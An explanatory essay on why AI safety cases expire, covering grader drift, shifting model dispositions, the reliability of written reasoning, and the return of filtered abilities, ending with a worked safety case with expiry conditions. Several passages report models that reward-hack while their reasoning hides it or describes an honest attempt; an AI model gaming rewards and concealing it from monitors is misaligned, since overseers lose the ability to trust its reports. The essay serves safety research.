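Every safety case uses past test results to support a claim about the coming months, so it assumes that those results will still hold, often without saying for how long. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The reviewers wanted to know how long the argument would stay valid and what observation would invalidate it. They worried most that the developer was working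 to build many of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking.

Safety cases make at least four kinds of claim that depend on time:

- A protective skill, such as an AI grader's ability to spot bad answers, will persist.
- A tendency that testers measured in one version will carry over to the next.
- A model's written reasoning will go on revealing what the model is doing.
- A dangerous ability is absent and will stay absent.

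### Graders and detectors

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, because people can't read millions of answers. When a newer version of the grader comes out, they may switch to it and leave everything else alone. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such switches on research proposals in machine learning:

| Grader update | Change in average score | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Share of the top 30% that changed |
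|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly no change | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The top 30% changed by 59%, compared with about 70% if the new selection had been random, so the old and new rankings had little in common. The software kept returning valid scores, so their format would not have alerted the user.

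The grader could still recognize flaws. It wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it separated good proposals from bad ones better than its predecessor did. Rewording the scoring prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the problem didn't appear when the same model graded code. Performance fell under one prompt, but a safety case that depended on those scores would still have failed.

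Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults in a new grader by their remedies. If the grader is uniformly harsher or more lenient, the user can adjust the scores. If it ranks items differently, the user has to grade the old items again. If it no longer tells items apart, the user shouldn't use it for that job. They estimate that a user can identify the fault before switching graders by running about 200 trial gradings. They settled the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, though the check also gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of graders.

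Newer graders aren't reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighboring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models as graders. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up gave a robust gain.

Keeping the old grader works only while its provider offers it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, lost access to one model version partway through. An upgrade within one model family also moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the study's five shifts, so a small check can find most changes of this size.

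A detector that looks for attacks has another problem, because attackers can learn what it misses. Suppose a detector catches 99% of known attacks but never catches one particular technique. If a share *s* of attackers use that technique, the detector's catch rate is

0.99 × (1 − *s*)

The detector catches 98% of attacks at *s* = 1% but just under half at *s* = 50%, even though its weights and its score on the original test stay the same. Similarly, KataGo began losing to people after the ring exploit became public, and its developers' repairs stopped known attacks better than new ones. A detector's test score supports a safety case only while attackers behave as they did in the test.

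The operator may also switch off a protective skill. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that a system near the limit of its computing resources may disable the component that checks its answers when demand is heavy.

### Tendencies that have to carry over

Safety tests often measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or flatters its users. Researchers call such a stable tendency a disposition. A new version can have different dispositions even if it is just as capable.

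*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second AI model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders counted harmful behaviors, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They weighted each behavior by its strength.

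The researchers ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. Both sets of tests used the model name `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October the ratio was roughly reversed.

The results most likely changed because OpenAI had put a new model behind the name, which is an alias. Two groups ran the tests, so a difference in procedure could explain some of the change. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a general change in procedure is unlikely.

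The change was for the better, but a safety case based on the August results would have been wrong by October, and the next change could be for the worse. A result for a fixed snapshot remains useful while that snapshot is in service, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is practically "for naught" if models can change this fast. Their tests also show that a model's behavior depends on the product as well as the date. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the API.

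A new version can also improve on some safety measures and get worse on others, much as negative flips accompany a higher average score. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was more honest than Opus 4.6 and better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, but modestly worse at avoiding excessive detail in harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. No one could have inferred these results from tests of Opus 4.6.

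### How small a shift can a test detect?

Before calling a difference between versions a change in disposition, a tester needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by testing each model twice and comparing the answers. In 40 comparisons on one group of questions, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and a typical one was about 3.

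These questions, 30 in all and each worded six ways, asked whether a model would take more money, access or influence than its task required. On one model they could reliably detect a shift of 3.2 points. The smallest detectable shift falls with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a shift of δ points takes about

*n* = 30 × (3.2/δ)²

questions. A safety case that allows a shift of only 1 point would need about 310. A report of "no change" from a smaller test could hide a shift larger than the case allows.

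Kaplan then trained the model, Qwen3.5-9B, further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows how many percentage points its share of acceptable answers moved, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

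The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but the same weights did far worse when Kaplan switched reasoning off. Measurements of internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. This suggests that the model's disposition had changed whether reasoning was on or off, and that reasoning kept most of the change out of the answers.

The experiment used two small open models and a deliberate change, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. But it does mean a safety test covers only the reasoning settings the testers used. Companies change those settings for reasons unrelated to safety, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026.

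### Written reasoning

Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or bad intentions. A safety case that relies on this assumes that any cheating or bad intentions will still show up in the reasoning after further training.

In October 2026 Google described how one of its training runs had accidentally undermined this assumption. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. This gave the model a reason to stop writing about such shortcuts as well as to stop taking them.

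Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end:

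| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts became more common, and those not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. Yet counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a 10% improvement, and counting hacking-related words would have shown a much larger one.

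In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the affected run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere. The result agrees with a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Kaplan describes. They penalized a model whenever an AI reader caught it misbehaving in its reasoning, and the model learned to misbehave while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

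Google says it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This policy helps, but developers can break it by accident, and reasoning can become misleading for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common training setting, which keeps a model close to its starting point, also led to misleading reasoning. The model cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

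A new design could also move some of a model's reasoning out of its written text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The report doesn't establish how much of Astra's reasoning is missing from its text, but evidence from older models about how much written reasoning reveals may not apply to a model that works this way.

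### Dangerous abilities

A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data (data filtering), or can train the finished model to lose the ability (unlearning). Training a model to refuse certain requests, or putting a filter in front of it, leaves the ability in place.

Filtering training data works to some extent. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of language models, found that filtered models kept their general skills but scored low on the knowledge researchers had tried to exclude. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Filtering out one sensitive class of proteins made the models worse at tasks involving that class and barely affected the rest.

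The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But filtering slowed the growth of the ability without stopping it. On one task involving the missing proteins, the filtered models gained about 36% as much from growing larger as the unfiltered models did.

Removed abilities can also return. In the protein study, a modest amount of further training restored most of the lost performance. Filtering is more durable than unlearning, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as easy to undo. Neither method justifies claiming that an ability is permanently gone, especially in a model with open weights.

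Outsiders can learn little about a model's abilities from its developer's intentions. Anthropic said it had experimented during training with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability relative to its other skills, but its announcement included no measured effect. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less advanced at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so that comparison can't show whether the experiment worked. A test would have to compare versions of Opus 4.7 trained with and without the reduction. Anthropic also added safeguards that block high-risk requests, so it wasn't relying on the reduction alone.

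An ability may also be absent from today's model and present in the next one. According to the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Google assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level too. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far the threshold is below the danger level and how fast the ability grows. If the ability doubles every *d* months, the time available is

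*d* × log₂(dangerous level / alert threshold)

If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, a threshold at half the dangerous level is reached 3.6 months before the dangerous level itself, and a threshold at a quarter is reached 7.2 months before. The doubling time comes from METR's time horizons on software tasks, and a particular dangerous skill could grow faster or slower.

### Why the two kinds of skill need opposite assumptions

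A safety argument needs protective skills to stay above a certain level and dangerous ones to stay below a certain level, so the two call for different measures. A filter protects people only as well as it works in service, so the relevant measure is its delivered performance, D(t). The risk from a dangerous ability depends on the highest level that anyone with access can reach, which is closer to the available frontier, A(t). That level may never fall if the weights are public.

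Test results also mean different things for the two claims. One success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or too little compute. A protective skill has to work nearly every time, so one success proves very little about it.

Anyone making a safety argument should give a reason for expecting a useful skill to last or a harmful one to stay lost. Both skills are stored in the same kind of weights, and the same processes change them. An unmodified file preserves a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so a company has good reason to expect an absent ability to stay absent for a while if it runs a fixed model on its own servers, doesn't let customers train it and controls which tools it can use. The company still has to check, because a new way of prompting the model could reveal an ability that the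 first tests missed.

The two possible errors also have different consequences. A company that wrongly assumes a filter has stopped working pays for an unnecessary test, but if it wrongly assumes the filter still works, other people may be harmed.

### What the rules require when a model changes

Company policies have used both events and elapsed time to decide when to test models again. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in further training and prompting had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, as well as existing models if a significant change in how OpenAI offers them means its earlier reports no longer apply.

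The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. They must update the report if the model's abilities, tendencies or tools change materially. If a company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Companies must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that haven't changed.

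The EU code covers losses of ability better than the company policies do, because it applies to material changes in either direction. The company still has to notice the change and judge whether it is material. A policy that calls for new tests when a model becomes more capable may not catch a grader that can no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

Fixed dates also become less useful as progress speeds up, and time horizons now more than triple in six months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that updating an assessment only on a schedule can leave it out of date when conditions change quickly and waste effort when they don't. It recommends recording the evidence for each assumption, so people know which assumptions to check after a new model or kind of attack appears.

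Under DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software, a change to an approved tool ends its approval unless the applicant shows that the approval is still valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes the same default for AI and argues that AI governance documents currently imply permanent validity. That description fits many published safety results, which carry no expiry date, but it is too sweeping for the EU code's rules on model reports.

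Repeating every test after every change would be expensive for companies that update their models monthly. *R-BED* (2026) suggests keeping a register of evidence instead. Each entry records the exact system the testers used, a review date and the changes that would put the result in doubt. A small change may require only a note or a person's confirmation, while a larger one requires a new test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends comparing each new version with the last and keeping the safety case up to date.

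### A short safety case with expiry conditions

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant on its own servers and finishes testing version 3 on January 4, 2027. It makes this claim:

> Until June 30, 2027, version 3 will give working help in response to fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help breaking into computers, if the requests resemble those in our tests.

The company records four pieces of evidence and what would end each one early:

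| What has to hold | Evidence | Ends early if |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking ability is absent | With all safeguards off, specialists got no working attack in 300 test tasks | The weights change, the assistant gets new tools or a higher effort limit, or anyone gets a working attack |
| The filter works | It blocked 490 of 500 harmful requests | Its provider changes or retires the model behind it, a weekly check falls below 95%, or someone publishes a way around it |
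| The assistant tends to refuse | It refused 97% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 95% with reasoning off | The weights, system prompt or default effort change |
| The written reasoning is informative | It mentioned 180 of 200 shortcuts that the model took in tests | Further training penalizes the reasoning, or a new design moves it out of the text |

The last row supports the first because specialists read the reasoning from the 300 tasks to check that the model hadn't failed on purpose. If that reasoning becomes uninformative, the evidence that the ability is absent gets weaker too.

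If the assistant's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all 300 independent tasks is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar tasks is below 1%. It claims only this 1% and treats the filter and the refusals as extra protection. Multiplying the 1% by the 2% of requests that get past the filter would give a rate of 0.02%, but that calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. Attackers will look for requests that get past the filter, and those may be the same requests that the assistant can carry out.

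In March the company lowers the assistant's default effort to save money. Customers can still choose the old maximum, so the results from the 300 hacking tasks remain valid, but the company has to repeat the refusal test at the new default. In May it raises the maximum effort. The refusal results still hold because the default hasn't changed, but the assistant might now complete an attack it couldn't finish before, so the company has to repeat the 300 tasks before customers get the new setting.
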